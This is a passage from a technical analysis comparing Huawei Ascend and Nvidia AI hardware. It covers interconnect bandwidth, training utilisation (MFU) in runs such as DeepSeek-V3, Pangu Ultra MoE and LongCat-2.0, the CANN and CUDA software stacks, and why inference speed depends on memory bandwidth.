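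The NVL72 is also non-blocking, so the two systems' bandwidth figures are comparable. A 910C has 44% of a Blackwell chip's link bandwidth but can reach 383 other chips at that speed instead of 71. It also computes more slowly, so it needs only about 1,900 operations per byte transferred to hide communication behind computation, compared with Blackwell's 2,800. Communication inside the domain is therefore somewhat easier to hide on Huawei's system. Outside the domain, a 910C has 50 GB/s of bandwidth, the same as a Blackwell chip in the GB200.

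Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had deployed more than 1,000 of these 910C systems, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

### The Atlas 950 SuperPoD and its headline bandwidth

Huawei announced its next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with up to 8,192 chips of the 950 series. Each cabinet holds 64 chips, 16 cabinets make a pod of 1,024, and another layer of switches connects eight pods. Huawei's figures imply that each chip has about 1 TB/s of interconnect bandwidth in one direction, slightly more than a Blackwell chip has in an NVL72.

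But the two numbers measure different things. Huawei's number is the injection bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can put data into the network. In a non-blocking network, the data also arrives at that rate. Epoch AI argues that Huawei can't build a non-blocking network for thousands of chips, so data for a distant chip has to share links and may queue at several points.

Bisection bandwidth, the total rate at which one half of the chips can send data to the other half, captures this difference. In an NVL72 it is 36 × 900 GB/s, or 32 TB/s. For 8,192 chips with 1 TB/s each, a non-blocking network would need about 4,100 TB/s. If the real network had a quarter of that, each chip would get 250 GB/s when all of them sent data only to the far half. Each would get up to 500 GB/s if they spread their data evenly over the system, because half of the data would stay on its own side.

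| System | Chips in domain | Bandwidth per chip, one way (GB/s) | Non-blocking | Bisection bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 server | 8 | 200 | yes | 0.8 |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 900 | yes | 32 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 392 | yes | 75 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | up to 8,192 announced | about 1,000 (injection) | no | not published |

The number of chips is also a poor measure of how fast they exchange data. Google links 9,216 of its own accelerators in one system, but each chip connects directly only to its neighbours in a grid, so speed depends on where the communicating chips are.

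The systems Huawei sells may also be smaller than those it announces. At a conference in July 2026 it exhibited a SuperPoD with 1,024 chips, which 陶 describes as expandable to 8,192. In September, Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026) reported that the next model, the Atlas 960, would raise the maximum from 1,024 chips to 4,096. Huawei's roadmap had listed 15,488 chips for the Atlas 960. Xinhua doesn't explain the difference, but 1,024 is the safer figure for the systems now in commercial service. A system of that size doesn't need the top layer of switches, so distance should matter less than in the full version.

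### How DeepSeek worked around the H800's links

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia designed to stay under a US limit of 600 GB/s on link bandwidth. An H800 can send 200 GB/s to the other chips in its server, compared with the H100's 450. Each chip had its own 50 GB/s network card for sending data to other servers, so bandwidth between servers was only four times lower than bandwidth within one.

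DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because the links between its chips were too slow for it. To fit the model in memory without it, the engineers stored some values in fewer bits and recomputed others instead of keeping them. They divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

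With eight experts per token, a token might have had to travel to all eight servers. To prevent this, DeepSeek changed the model so that the router ranks the servers by how well their best experts suit the token, then chooses experts from no more than four servers. The token crosses the network once per server, and the faster internal links pass it on to the chips that hold its experts. The internal links deliver 160 GB/s in practice, 3.2 times the network card's 50 GB/s, so a token can reach an average of 3.2 experts per server without taking longer. DeepSeek could therefore have used up to 13 experts per token with the same network traffic.

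Even so, communication between servers took about as long as computation, so without overlap the chips would have spent about half their time waiting. DeepSeek wrote a schedule called DualPipe, which pairs a micro-batch on its forward pass with another on its backward pass. While the chip computes attention or experts for one, it dispatches or combines tokens for the other. DualPipe also feeds micro-batches into the pipeline from both ends, which shortens the bubbles, the periods when chips sit idle waiting for other stages. With 16 stages and typical timings, the bubbles are about 70% shorter than under the standard schedule, according to DeepSeek's formula. In the training step that Zhao and colleagues measured, bubbles still took up 2.06 of 19.9 seconds.

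Hiding the communication also used up computing capacity. DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 multiprocessors, or 15%, to move data. Zhao and colleagues ask chipmakers to build separate hardware for this work.

DeepSeek didn't publish a matching run on H100s, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the H800's slower links reduced its training speed. The papers do show that a skilled team can work around most of this limitation by designing its model for the chip. A team training a wide dense model with tensor parallelism would have found the H800 harder to use.

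### Topology-aware training on Ascend SuperPoDs

Huawei's users face a similar problem at a larger scale, since bandwidth falls about eightfold at the edge of a 384-chip SuperPoD. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents training software that handles traffic inside and between SuperPoDs differently. Standard FSDP software packs many small pieces of data into one buffer before sending them and unpacks them on arrival. This suits slow networks, where each message has a high fixed overhead. Inside a SuperPoD, the new software skips the packing and sends each set of weights directly. Between SuperPoDs, it still combines gradients into large messages, but the chips finish the backward pass before waiting for them.

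The team, from Huawei and Zhejiang University, tested it on the 910C generation:

- On 8 chips, a step in training a 30-billion-weight expert model took 2.61 seconds instead of 3.72 with PyTorch's standard FSDP, a reduction of 29.7%. The chips exchanged the same amount of data, but the time they spent waiting for it fell from 917 to 255 milliseconds.
- On 64 chips, a step for a dense model of about 7 billion weights took 4.61 seconds instead of 6.19 with Megatron, a widely used training program. That is 25.5% less.

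These are large gains from software alone, and they suggest that standard programs waste much of the SuperPoD's link bandwidth. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from treating the two kinds of link differently. The researchers compared whole systems with slightly different settings, and ran each only once in the 64-chip test. All their tests would fit within one SuperPoD, so they hardly tested the method on the slow links outside it.

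The team also trained a mixture-of-experts model with 505 billion weights on 384 chips, with no baseline run for comparison. The chips computed for 65.1% of each step and waited for communication for 31.4%. FSDP traffic took only 2.9% of the step, while sending tokens to experts took 19.5%. If the software could hide all of the communication wait, training would run about 1.46 times as fast. Expert parallelism can therefore slow training substantially even on a non-blocking network of this size.

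### Which workloads gain from a large domain

A large domain mainly helps inference with wide expert parallelism, which spreads a model's experts over as many chips as possible. Each chip then holds and runs fewer experts, which helps when the chips are slow. Zuo and colleagues spread DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with V3's design, over 320 dies (two per 910C), with one expert on each. DeepSeek served the model from groups of 144 H800s, with three experts on each chip and an ordinary network connecting the 18 servers. Wide expert parallelism is therefore possible without a large domain, but communication limits its speed sooner.

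The messages in wide expert parallelism are small. One token's vector is about 7 KB, which takes 8 nanoseconds to send at 900 GB/s, far less than the few microseconds of delay on any of these networks. Epoch AI therefore argues that the SuperPoD's lower bandwidth between distant chips could matter less for wide expert parallelism than for other work, if Huawei's software keeps most of the traffic local.

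Large domains also help programs that share stored data. On CloudMatrix, every chip can read saved KV caches from a shared memory pool at the same speed, so the software can send a request to whichever chip is free, even if another server computed the cache.

Data parallelism gains little from a larger high-bandwidth domain. In the backward pass of a dense model, the chips perform about four operations per weight for each token, and averaging the gradients takes about four bytes of traffic per weight, so each token in the batch adds about one operation per byte. At 700 TFLOP/s and 40 GB/s, the chips can average the gradients without pausing computation if each copy of the model processes at least 17,500 tokens per step. Sun and colleagues' largest run used 3.1 million tokens per step, which would be enough for about 180 copies. Pipeline parallelism sends even less data, and a model that fits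 in one eight-chip server gains nothing from a larger domain.

### Optics, power and failures

Large domains need optical links because copper doesn't reach from rack to rack. Each link has a transceiver at each end to convert electrical signals into light and back. A CloudMatrix 384 contains 6,912 transceivers, or 18 per chip, according to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, a SemiAnalysis analysis by Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025). They rate each transceiver at 400 gigabits per second, while Tom's Hardware gives 800. The lower figure fits better, since seven 400-gigabit links add up to the 2,800 gigabits per second that Tom's Hardware itself lists for each chip.

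Nvidia announced an optical system with 256 H100s in 2022 but never put it into production. Patel and colleagues write that it was too expensive, used too much power and was unreliable because of all its transceivers.

Tom's Hardware lists the CloudMatrix at 559 kW and the GB200 NVL72 at 145 kW. The CloudMatrix has 1.7 times the peak performance, so it uses 2.3 times as much power per operation. Optics account for only part of the difference, because the 910C is also a less efficient chip. Patel and colleagues think China can supply the extra power, since it is short of chips rather than electricity. For the Atlas 960, Huawei plans to convert signals to light within a few centimetres of the chip, which it expects to save power and reduce delays.

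Ordinary networks also cost more per chip as they grow. Zhao and colleagues estimate $4,390 per chip for DeepSeek's two-layer design, which can connect up to 16,384 chips, and $7,500 for a three-layer network that can connect 65,536.

Systems with more parts also fail more often. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 chips, the run stopped 419 times in 54 days, or once every three hours. 陶 blames the ordinary network between servers, but the chips, memory and cables in a larger scale-up domain can fail too. Zhao and colleagues report that fast links drop out intermittently, and that even brief interruptions can slow or crash programs that rely on expert parallelism. If a transceiver lasted a million hours on average, a CloudMatrix would lose one about every six days. A system of 8,192 chips with the same number of transceivers per chip would lose one every seven hours.

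## How much of the hardware training runs use

Slow memory, slow links and failed parts reduce the work a training cluster completes. Engineers usually report the effect of slow memory and links as model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' peak performance used for the arithmetic the model itself requires. Developers of large models typically report an MFU between 30% and 50%, but they calculate it in different ways, and it usually leaves out chips with no job assigned and time lost to failures.

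### What MFU counts

The usual formula is:

**MFU = 6 × active weights × tokens per second ÷ (number of chips × peak performance)**

In the forward pass, the chips do one multiplication and one addition for each active weight, meaning each weight the model uses for a given token. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic, so training takes about six operations per active weight for each token. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only a few percent of them.

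DeepSeek's training of V3 shows how the formula works. Zhao and colleagues measured 272.8 billion tokens per day on 2,048 H800s, or 3.16 million per second. V3 uses 37 billion weights per token, so training at that rate required 7.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The chips' combined 16-bit peak was 2.03 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which gives an MFU of 34.6%.

Hardware FLOPs utilisation counts everything the chips compute, including arithmetic they repeat to save memory. If a program discards all its intermediate results in the forward pass and recomputes them later, it performs eight operations per weight instead of six. Its hardware utilisation is then a third higher than its MFU, though it trains on no more tokens. Google introduced MFU in its 2022 paper on the language model PaLM, and reported 46.2% MFU and 57.8% hardware utilisation for the same run.

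The "GPU utilisation" in Nvidia's monitoring tools is the share of time in which at least one program is running on the chip. An H100 that only multiplies matrices by single vectors would show 100%, although it runs at 0.3% of its peak. A chip waiting for data from other chips can also show 100%, because the program that handles the transfer counts as running.

### Failures and idle chips

A fleet of chips loses capacity in three ways: arithmetic units wait for data during a run, failures interrupt the run, and some chips have no run assigned to them. These losses compound. If the chips run at 40% MFU, 90% of the time in each job is productive, and the chips are assigned to jobs 60% of the time, the fleet delivers about 22% of its peak.

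Training programs regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of everything they need to resume. A failure destroys the work done since the last checkpoint, on average half the time between checkpoints, and restarting takes more time. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a 10-minute restart and a failure every three hours, a cluster loses 25 of every 180 minutes, or 14%. With a failure every hour, it loses 42%. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 stopped about every three hours, but Meta reported more than 90% productive time, so the run lost less than 19 minutes per stop on average.

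Idle chips may be China's largest source of lost compute. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing Chinese media, that up to 80% of the country's newly built AI computing capacity was unused. Local governments and inexperienced investors had built many of the centres in remote regions with cheap power, too far from users for fast inference. In July 2025 Reuters put utilisation at many government-backed centres at 20% to 30%. These figures measure how much capacity customers had taken up, so any loss in MFU is additional. At 25% take-up, 30% MFU and 90% productive time, a centre would deliver less than 7% of its peak.

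Both reports are more than a year old, and neither shows that a leading AI developer had chips to spare. Much of the idle capacity was in small centres with a mix of chips. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) points out that accelerators from different Chinese makers use different software, links and number formats, so they can't easily work together on one training run. These chips could still be useful for experiments, fine-tuning and inference. Cunningham estimates that the final training run may take a fifth or less of the computation used to develop a model.

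### Results on Nvidia chips

The best-known MFU figures come from dense models that are now several years old. Google trained PaLM on 6,144 of its own accelerators. In 2024, Meta reported an MFU of 38% to 43% for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which it trained on up to 16,384 H100s. MFU fell from 43% to 41% when Meta went from 8,192 chips to 16,384, because each copy of the model then processed fewer tokens per step.

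Mixture-of-experts models usually have lower MFU, since each expert receives only some of the tokens and the chips have to exchange tokens. *ForgeTrain* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on H100s with Megatron, the standard training program. MFU was 42% to 49% on four dense models, but only 23.5% on a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion weights. The tests used at most eight chips, so slow networks between servers can't explain the gap. Comparing the MFU of a mixture-of-experts model on Huawei chips with that of a dense model on Nvidia chips therefore partly measures the difference between the models.

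### How Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE

Huawei's Pangu Team reported an MFU of 30.0% in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). The team trained the model, which has 718 billion weights, 39 billion of them active, on about 6,000 Ascend NPUs. An earlier setup with about 4,000 NPUs had reached 18.9%. Throughput rose from 0.61 million to 1.46 million tokens per second, or from about 153 to 243 per chip. The per-chip gain of 59% matches the gain in MFU, so the improvement doesn't depend on how Huawei calculates MFU.

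The team lists how much each group of changes added. Starting from 18.9%, its percentages imply these steps:

1. **Less recomputation (21.9%).** The program had been recomputing whole layers to save memory. It now recomputes only selected values and moves others to the server's ordinary memory until it needs them.
2. **Hidden communication (24.3%).** As in DeepSeek's run, the chips compute on one micro-batch while they send data for another, and each server's faster internal links pass tokens on to the experts. The team says that 95% of communication now overlaps with computation.
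3. **Faster hosts (28.2%).** Each server's ordinary processor, the host, tells the NPUs what to do next. If it falls behind, they stand idle, and one slow server can hold up the whole cluster. The engineers removed points where chips had to wait for the host and launched long matrix products earlier, so that the host could prepare the next steps in the meantime.
4. **Fused operations (30.0%).** The team combined more of the model's small steps into single programs.

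The largest gain came from the hosts, which don't appear in any comparison of chip datasheets. The team also reports a 10% relative gain in MFU from moving busy experts to less busy chips, but doesn't list this method among these steps.

Part of the result comes from the model's design. Before training, the team simulated about 10,000 designs and chose one that suited the Ascend. Its matrix dimensions are multiples of 256, because the chip's matrix unit works on blocks of 16 × 16 numbers. The simulator predicted a training step of 15.49 seconds, and the real one took 17.20. The difference suggests that the team could have gained little more without changing the design or writing faster programs for individual operations.

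A customer who moves a model designed for Nvidia chips to the Ascend may start with much lower utilisation. A team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute made this move with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights.

### Post-training DeepSeek-V4 on Ascend

The Shenzhen team continued training the finished model on a CloudMatrix 384 system, adjusting all the model's weights. With the published open-source settings, the team got an MFU of 11.67%. After its changes, MFU rose to 34.22%, or 2.93 times as much, according to *SLAI T-Rex* (2026).

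Before the changes, communication took 52% of the time that programs were running on the chips. Tensor and data parallelism accounted for 25.2 percentage points of this, and transfers between pipeline stages for 19.2, largely because some stages had to wait for others. Expert traffic accounted for only 7.6 points because the SuperPoD's links are fast.

The team therefore used a schedule that gives each device several shorter pipeline stages, which reduces waiting, instead of DeepSeek's DualPipe. DualPipe hides the delay from expert traffic, which was the main problem on the H800, but it keeps roughly twice as many weights and gradients on each device. The run already needed up to 54.6 GB of the 64 GB of memory on each Ascend 910C die. The team also halved the number of chips that share each attention layer, so the chips have fewer partial results to add up.

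To free memory on the chips, the program keeps the running averages of the gradients in the server's ordinary memory. It loads them in chunks, updating one chunk while it fetches the next and writes back the previous one. The freed space lets the chips process more tokens at once and recompute less.

Communication explains only part of the low initial utilisation. The attention mechanism in DeepSeek-V4 reads selected parts of the text, and its programs took about a quarter of all computing time, more than the main programs for multiplying matrices took. During the attention mechanism's backward pass, the arithmetic circuits it uses were active less than 10% of the time. The chip spent most of the remaining time moving data and selecting which data to fetch.

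This was post-training, which takes much less time than training a model from scratch. Both use the same kind of computation, so the MFU is informative about both, but it gives little evidence of how well the system would perform over months of training on tens of thousands of chips.

### Why MFU figures compare badly

The developers of these models reported:

| Model | Year | Chips | Type | Reported MFU |
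|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 2022 | 6,144 Google TPU v4 | dense | 46.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 8,192–16,384 Nvidia H100 | dense | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 2,048 Nvidia H800 | experts | 38.9% or 43.7% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | 2025 | about 6,000 Huawei Ascend | experts | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (post-training) | 2026 | Huawei Ascend 910C | experts | 34.2% |

DeepSeek-V3 has two utilisation values because its developers counted attention in two ways. Each token refers only to earlier ones, so the model needs just half of the table of attention scores. Counting this half gives 38.9%, and counting the whole table, as Megatron does, gives 43.7%. The formula with six operations per weight leaves out the table, which involves no weights, and gives 34.6%. All three figures are for the same run at the same speed.

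This choice matters more for longer texts. *Hunyuan-Large* (2024), a report by the Chinese internet company Tencent on its model of that name, uses about 9.59 operations per active weight instead of six, to account for attention over long texts and the use of experts. With that count, an MFU of 30% would become 48%.

MFU also depends on which peak throughput is used to calculate it. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix arithmetic in FP8 but calculated MFU from the H800's 16-bit peak. Using the FP8 peak would halve the figure, as would using Nvidia's 16-bit peak for sparse matrices. Huawei's listed peaks include the vector units, which lowers MFU on its chips.

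Pangu Ultra MoE shows how far these choices can move a figure. At 1.46 million tokens per second and 39 billion active weights, the usual formula gives 57 TFLOP/s per NPU. The reported MFU of 30% would then imply a peak of only 190 TFLOP/s. The team modelled its system on the Ascend 910B, which has one die. If its peak were half that of the two-die 910C, or 376 TFLOP/s, the MFU would be 15%. Huawei probably also counted attention operations, which the usual formula leaves out. If the texts were 8,192 tokens long, as in the team's small test, counting the full table of attention scores would add about half again and raise the MFU to 23%. Huawei also sold slower versions of the 910B, which could account for most of the remaining gap.

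By the same formula, an H800 in DeepSeek's run did 342 TFLOP/s of useful work, six times as much as an NPU in Huawei's. The reported MFUs of 38.9% and 30.0% are much closer. The gap comes from the H800's higher peak, DeepSeek's use of FP8 and the different ways of counting.

He et al. avoided most of these problems by counting every operation exactly and using one method for both makers' chips. On a model with a billion weights, standard software reached an MFU of 48.5% on two H100s and 40.2% on two Ascend 910s. In this test, Huawei's disadvantage in utilisation was much smaller than its disadvantage in peak performance. But two chips exchange little data, and the same model's MFU on 32 Ascend chips was 33.6%.

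### LongCat-2.0 on 50,000 Chinese chips

Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, released LongCat-2.0 in June 2026 and said it had trained the model entirely on domestic chips. It is the largest known training run of this kind. *LongCat-2.0*, the company's model card, gives about 48 billion active weights and more than 35 trillion tokens. The computation was therefore about

6 × 48 × 10⁹ × 35 × 10¹² ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

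plus whatever attention added. Meituan's previous large model, LongCat-Flash, needed about a third as much. The company trained it on more than 20 trillion tokens within 30 days, according to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025).

To estimate how long LongCat-2.0 took, analysts have to supply several numbers that Meituan didn't publish:

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
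| Active weights | about 48 billion | Meituan |
| Tokens | more than 35 trillion | Meituan |
| Chips | more than 50,000 | Meituan |
| Duration | more than a month | Meituan |
| Type of chip | Ascend 910B or 910C | inferred by analysts |
| MFU | 30% | assumed by Cunningham, from Pangu Ultra MoE |
| Productive time | 40–75% | assumed by Cunningham |

The number of chips comes from a company statement reported in The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. The duration comes from Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of a Meituan post.

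If each chip has a peak of 376 TFLOP/s, 50,000 of them at 30% MFU perform 5.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. The run would then take:

- 21 days with no lost time
- 23 days at 90% productive time
- 28 days at 75%
- 34 days at 60%
- 52 days at 40%

Cunningham's main estimate is 33 days, or 1.7 million accelerator-days. This matches the calculation if productive time is a little over 60%, and it fits "more than a month". But the agreement doesn't confirm the assumptions, because the duration depends only on MFU multiplied by productive time. A run of 31 days implies a product of 20%, which could mean 30% MFU and 67% productive time, or 22% MFU and 90% productive time.

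The estimate also applies the 30% from Huawei's report, which probably counts attention, to an operation count that leaves attention out. It is safer to use the 57 TFLOP/s of useful work that each of Huawei's NPUs did, calculated with the same formula as the operation count. At that speed, training LongCat-2.0 would have taken 41 days without interruptions, or 46 days at 90% productive time. Meituan's "more than a month" therefore doesn't imply that the cluster was out of action for a third of the time.

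The type of chip is uncertain too. Meituan said that its chips had far less memory than the H800's 80 GB and that memory was the main bottleneck, according to TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM*. Cunningham concludes that they can't have been 910Cs, which have 128 GB, and suggests the 910B, which has 64 GB. However, engineers often treat each die of a 910C as a separate device with 64 GB, as the Shenzhen team did. Meituan also grouped its chips into superpods of up to 48 machines, which matches the CloudMatrix 384's 48 servers of eight 910Cs each, so the 910C seems more likely. The estimates above still hold if Meituan counted dies, but they fall by half if it counted whole 910Cs, because the cluster then had twice the peak performance. In that case, a run of more than a month would mean that Meituan used at most 10% of the cluster's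 peak performance.

Meituan says engineers never had to roll the run back to an earlier checkpoint because training had gone wrong. Its safeguards included checks for memory bits that flip at random and calculations that give identical results when repeated, which makes errors easier to find. If the claim is true, a Chinese cluster of this size can stay stable for weeks.

Other claims about the run are harder to use. xyzlabs's *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* cites a Chinese article that credits Meituan with an MFU above 30%, a 1.5-fold increase in MFU and 70% fewer daily failures. Cunningham attributes the last two to Huawei and notes that neither has a stated baseline. In the earlier checkpoint example, 70% fewer failures would cut the lost time from 42% to 12.5% if the cluster had been failing every hour, but only from 4% to 1% if it had been failing every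 ten hours.

### High utilisation on a slow chip

A slow chip can have a high MFU and still do little work. Even at 100% MFU, an H20 would perform 148 TFLOP/s, which an H100 reaches at 15% MFU. A high MFU is also easier to achieve on the H20, because its memory and links are fast compared with its arithmetic. To hide the time spent sending data, the H20 has to perform only about 330 operations per byte sent, compared with about 2,200 for the H100.

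Tencent may have trained Hunyuan-Large on H20s. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) report in *Whack-a-Chip* that the instructions Tencent published with the model mention this chip. They present the model as evidence that better software can overcome hardware limits. Tencent used mixture-of-experts layers, 16-bit arithmetic and a form of fully sharded data parallelism. The H20's 96 GB of memory also helped, since it leaves more room for a large model than the H100's 80 GB.

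The evidence is indirect. The published scripts move weights and the running averages of gradients into the servers' ordinary memory, which suits fine-tuning on a few machines better than a run over 7 trillion tokens, so Tencent may have used other chips for the main run. The code only narrows the choice to Nvidia's recent datacentre chips.

Hunyuan-Large has 52 billion active weights, so its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual formula. If Tencent did use H20s, 10,000 of them at an MFU of 50% would have taken 34 days. The same number of H100s at 40% would have taken 6.4 days, and 1,900 H100s would have taken 34 days. Despite its higher MFU, Tencent would have needed more than five times as many H20s as H100s to finish in the same time, with a corresponding increase in servers, power and networking.

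In 16-bit arithmetic, the kind Gupta and colleagues say Tencent used, the H20 has 15% of the H100's performance. They put it at three quarters, which understates the gap. Software can make it possible to train a good model on such chips, but the limit on arithmetic still determines how many chips the developer has to buy or how long it has to wait.

### CANN and CUDA

The share of a chip's peak performance that developers can use depends heavily on the chip's software. Nvidia has been developing CUDA, its platform for programming its chips, since 2007. Huawei's counterpart is CANN. Both include a compiler, a library of kernels (small programs that each perform one operation on the chip) and software for communication between chips. Developers usually write models in PyTorch, which calls these kernels.

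CANN seems to work well for standard operations. In the Shenzhen team's measurements, the Ascend's matrix units were busy 85% to 95% of the time while running the main matrix multiplication kernels. New or unusual operations caused problems. When an operation had no specialised kernel, PyTorch broke it into many small steps, and one training step launched more than 200,000 kernels. About 40,000 of these only converted numbers from one format to another, which took 6% of computing time.

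Writing the missing kernels is harder than writing kernels for Nvidia chips. The programmer has to decide explicitly how to split the data and when to move each piece, and write matching code for the host and the NPU. There are also far fewer published examples to learn from. Sun and colleagues cut training time by 25% to 30% with new software, which also suggests that the platform is still immature.

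DeepSeek's experience suggests that software and the stability of the hardware can also decide whether a run succeeds at all. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips after the Chinese authorities encouraged it to. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept trying to make the Ascend work for inference. People in the industry blamed unstable chips, slow links between chips and weaker software.

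The report relies on unnamed sources, and DeepSeek hasn't published an account of what went wrong. It also describes only one company at one time. Huawei had already trained Pangu Ultra MoE by then, with its own engineers and a model designed for the chip, and Meituan completed LongCat-2.0 within a year. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of V4's training, but it's unclear which part. Cunningham believes that DeepSeek and Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, still keep their Nvidia chips for the most important runs.

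AI coding agents could now narrow the software gap. He and colleagues had agents write a new training program for each combination of model and chip, with the standard software as a reference. The agents needed 12 to 20 rounds of improvement to outperform Megatron on H100s, but only three to five to outperform the standard software on Ascend chips, which suggests that the Ascend software was less well optimised. For the model with a billion weights, they raised MFU from 40.2% to 46.4% on the Ascend and from 48.5% to 50.8% on the H100, cutting the gap between the chips from 8.3 percentage points to 4.4. The Shenzhen team also built an agent to write faster kernels for DeepSeek-V4. Agents can make up for some of the missing examples and experts, but He and colleagues tested theirs on no more than 32 Ascend chips. Failures and slow networks matter much less at that scale than in a cluster of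 50,000.

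## Why inference speed depends on memory bandwidth

In training, a chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights. When it generates an answer for a single user, it has to read all the weights for every token. Memory bandwidth therefore matters much more for inference than for training, so a chip with slow arithmetic but fast memory, such as the H20, can still perform well at inference.

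### Prefill

Suppose a user sends a 4,096-token prompt to a dense model with 70 billion weights, using FP8 for both storage and computation. The chip has the whole prompt from the start, so it can process all the tokens together. In each layer, it reads the weights once, multiplies them by 4,096 vectors, and saves a set of numbers for each token in the KV cache to use when computing attention for later tokens.

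Each token takes two operations per weight, so the prompt takes 2 × 70 × 10⁹ × 4,096 ≈ 5.7 × 10¹⁴ operations. An H100 can read the weights in 21 ms but needs at least 290 ms for the arithmetic. An H20 can read them in 17.5 ms but needs at least 1.94 seconds for the arithmetic. Prefill is therefore compute-bound on both chips, and the H100 is 6.7 times as fast. Prefill is memory-bound only for prompts below about 295 tokens on the H100 and 37 on the H20.

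Attention adds about 4% to the arithmetic at this length, but its operation count grows with the square of the prompt's length. At 100,000 tokens, attention takes nearly as many operations as multiplying by the weights.

Servers can skip much of this work by keeping KV caches from earlier requests. Each turn of a conversation repeats everything before it, so a chip with a saved cache only has to process the new part. Zuo and colleagues tested this on Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 with 4,096-token prompts. When the chips could reuse 90% of each prompt, they measured 2.28 times the prefill throughput, and the wait for the first token fell by 59%, from about 2.5 seconds to about 1 second. Loading the saved caches over the SuperPod's fast links gave up to 1.52 times the throughput of loading them over the ordinary datacentre network.

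### Decode

The chip can't process the tokens of an answer together, because each one depends on the one before. At every step it reads the weights and the KV cache, and produces one token per user. The step can't end before the chip has read all of this data, so

**time per step ≥ (bytes of weights + bytes of KV cache) ÷ memory bandwidth**

The step also takes at least as long as its number of operations divided by the chip's peak operations per second. For one user with a short conversation, the H100 needs 70 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s = 20.9 ms to read the weights and 0.07 ms for the arithmetic. It can therefore produce at most 48 tokens per second.

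Operators improve on this by batching, or serving many users in the same step. The chip still reads the weights once per step, but applies them to one token from each user. With 100 users, the step still takes 20.9 ms if their caches are small, so the chip produces 4,800 tokens per second instead of 48. Reading the weights stops being the limit at about 295 users, when the arithmetic also takes 20.9 ms.

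Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches for the same benefit. In DeepSeek-V3, the average expert receives only one thirty-second of the batch.

Batching doesn't reduce the reading of KV caches, because each user has a different one. The size of a standard cache is

**bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × bytes per number**

The 2 is there because attention stores two vectors, a key and a value. KV heads are the separate sets of keys and values in each layer. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8 KV heads with 128 numbers each, so its cache takes 164 KB per token in FP8. A conversation of 8,192 tokens takes 1.34 GB and one of 100,000 tokens takes 16.4 GB. Five users with conversations of that length have more data in their caches than the model has in its weights. (Many newer models have much smaller caches.)

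In this model, attention performs only about 16 operations per byte of cache during decode, whatever the batch size. This is below the FP8 ridge points of both the H20 (74 operations per byte) and the H100 (591), so attention stays memory-bound on both chips.

### Where the H20 overtakes the H100

The table applies both limits to the 70-billion-weight model and ignores the KV cache.

| Users in the batch | H100, time per step (ms) | H20, time per step (ms) | H20 speed relative to H100 |
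|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 | 17.5 | 1.19 |
| 37 | 20.9 | 17.5 | 1.19 |
| 44 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 20.9 | 47.3 | 0.44 |
| 295 | 20.9 | 139.5 | 0.15 |

As in the roofline comparison, the H20 leads by 19% until it becomes compute-bound, which happens here at about 37 users. It falls behind from about 44 users.

Long conversations favour the H20, because they add reading rather than arithmetic. If the chips process the weights and the caches one after the other, the two chips are equally fast at these batch sizes:

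- 51 users with 8,192 tokens each
- 98 users with 32,768 tokens each
- no batch size above about 50,600 tokens, where the H20 is always faster

A program that reads the caches of half the users while doing the weight arithmetic for the other half would help the H20 even more. If the two steps overlapped perfectly, the crossover would move to 144 users at 8,192 tokens and disappear above about 11,800 tokens.

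Most of these batches are too large for any single chip, but dividing the model among eight chips does not change the crossovers, because bandwidth and arithmetic throughput both grow eightfold. Eight H100s have 570 GB left for caches after storing the weights. Without overlap, conversations longer than about 34,000 tokens fill that space before the batch reaches the crossover.

Conversations of that length are now common. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) replayed recorded sessions of a coding agent. In their tests of DeepSeek-V4 Pro, half of the requests had more than 88,000 input tokens, while the median output was 413 tokens. But DeepSeek-V4 has a far smaller cache per token than Llama 3, so its crossover would come at much longer conversations.

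SemiAnalysis claimed in 2023 that the H20 was over 20% faster than the H100 at inference. The H20 has 19% more memory bandwidth, so the claim is about right for decode with small batches or long conversations.

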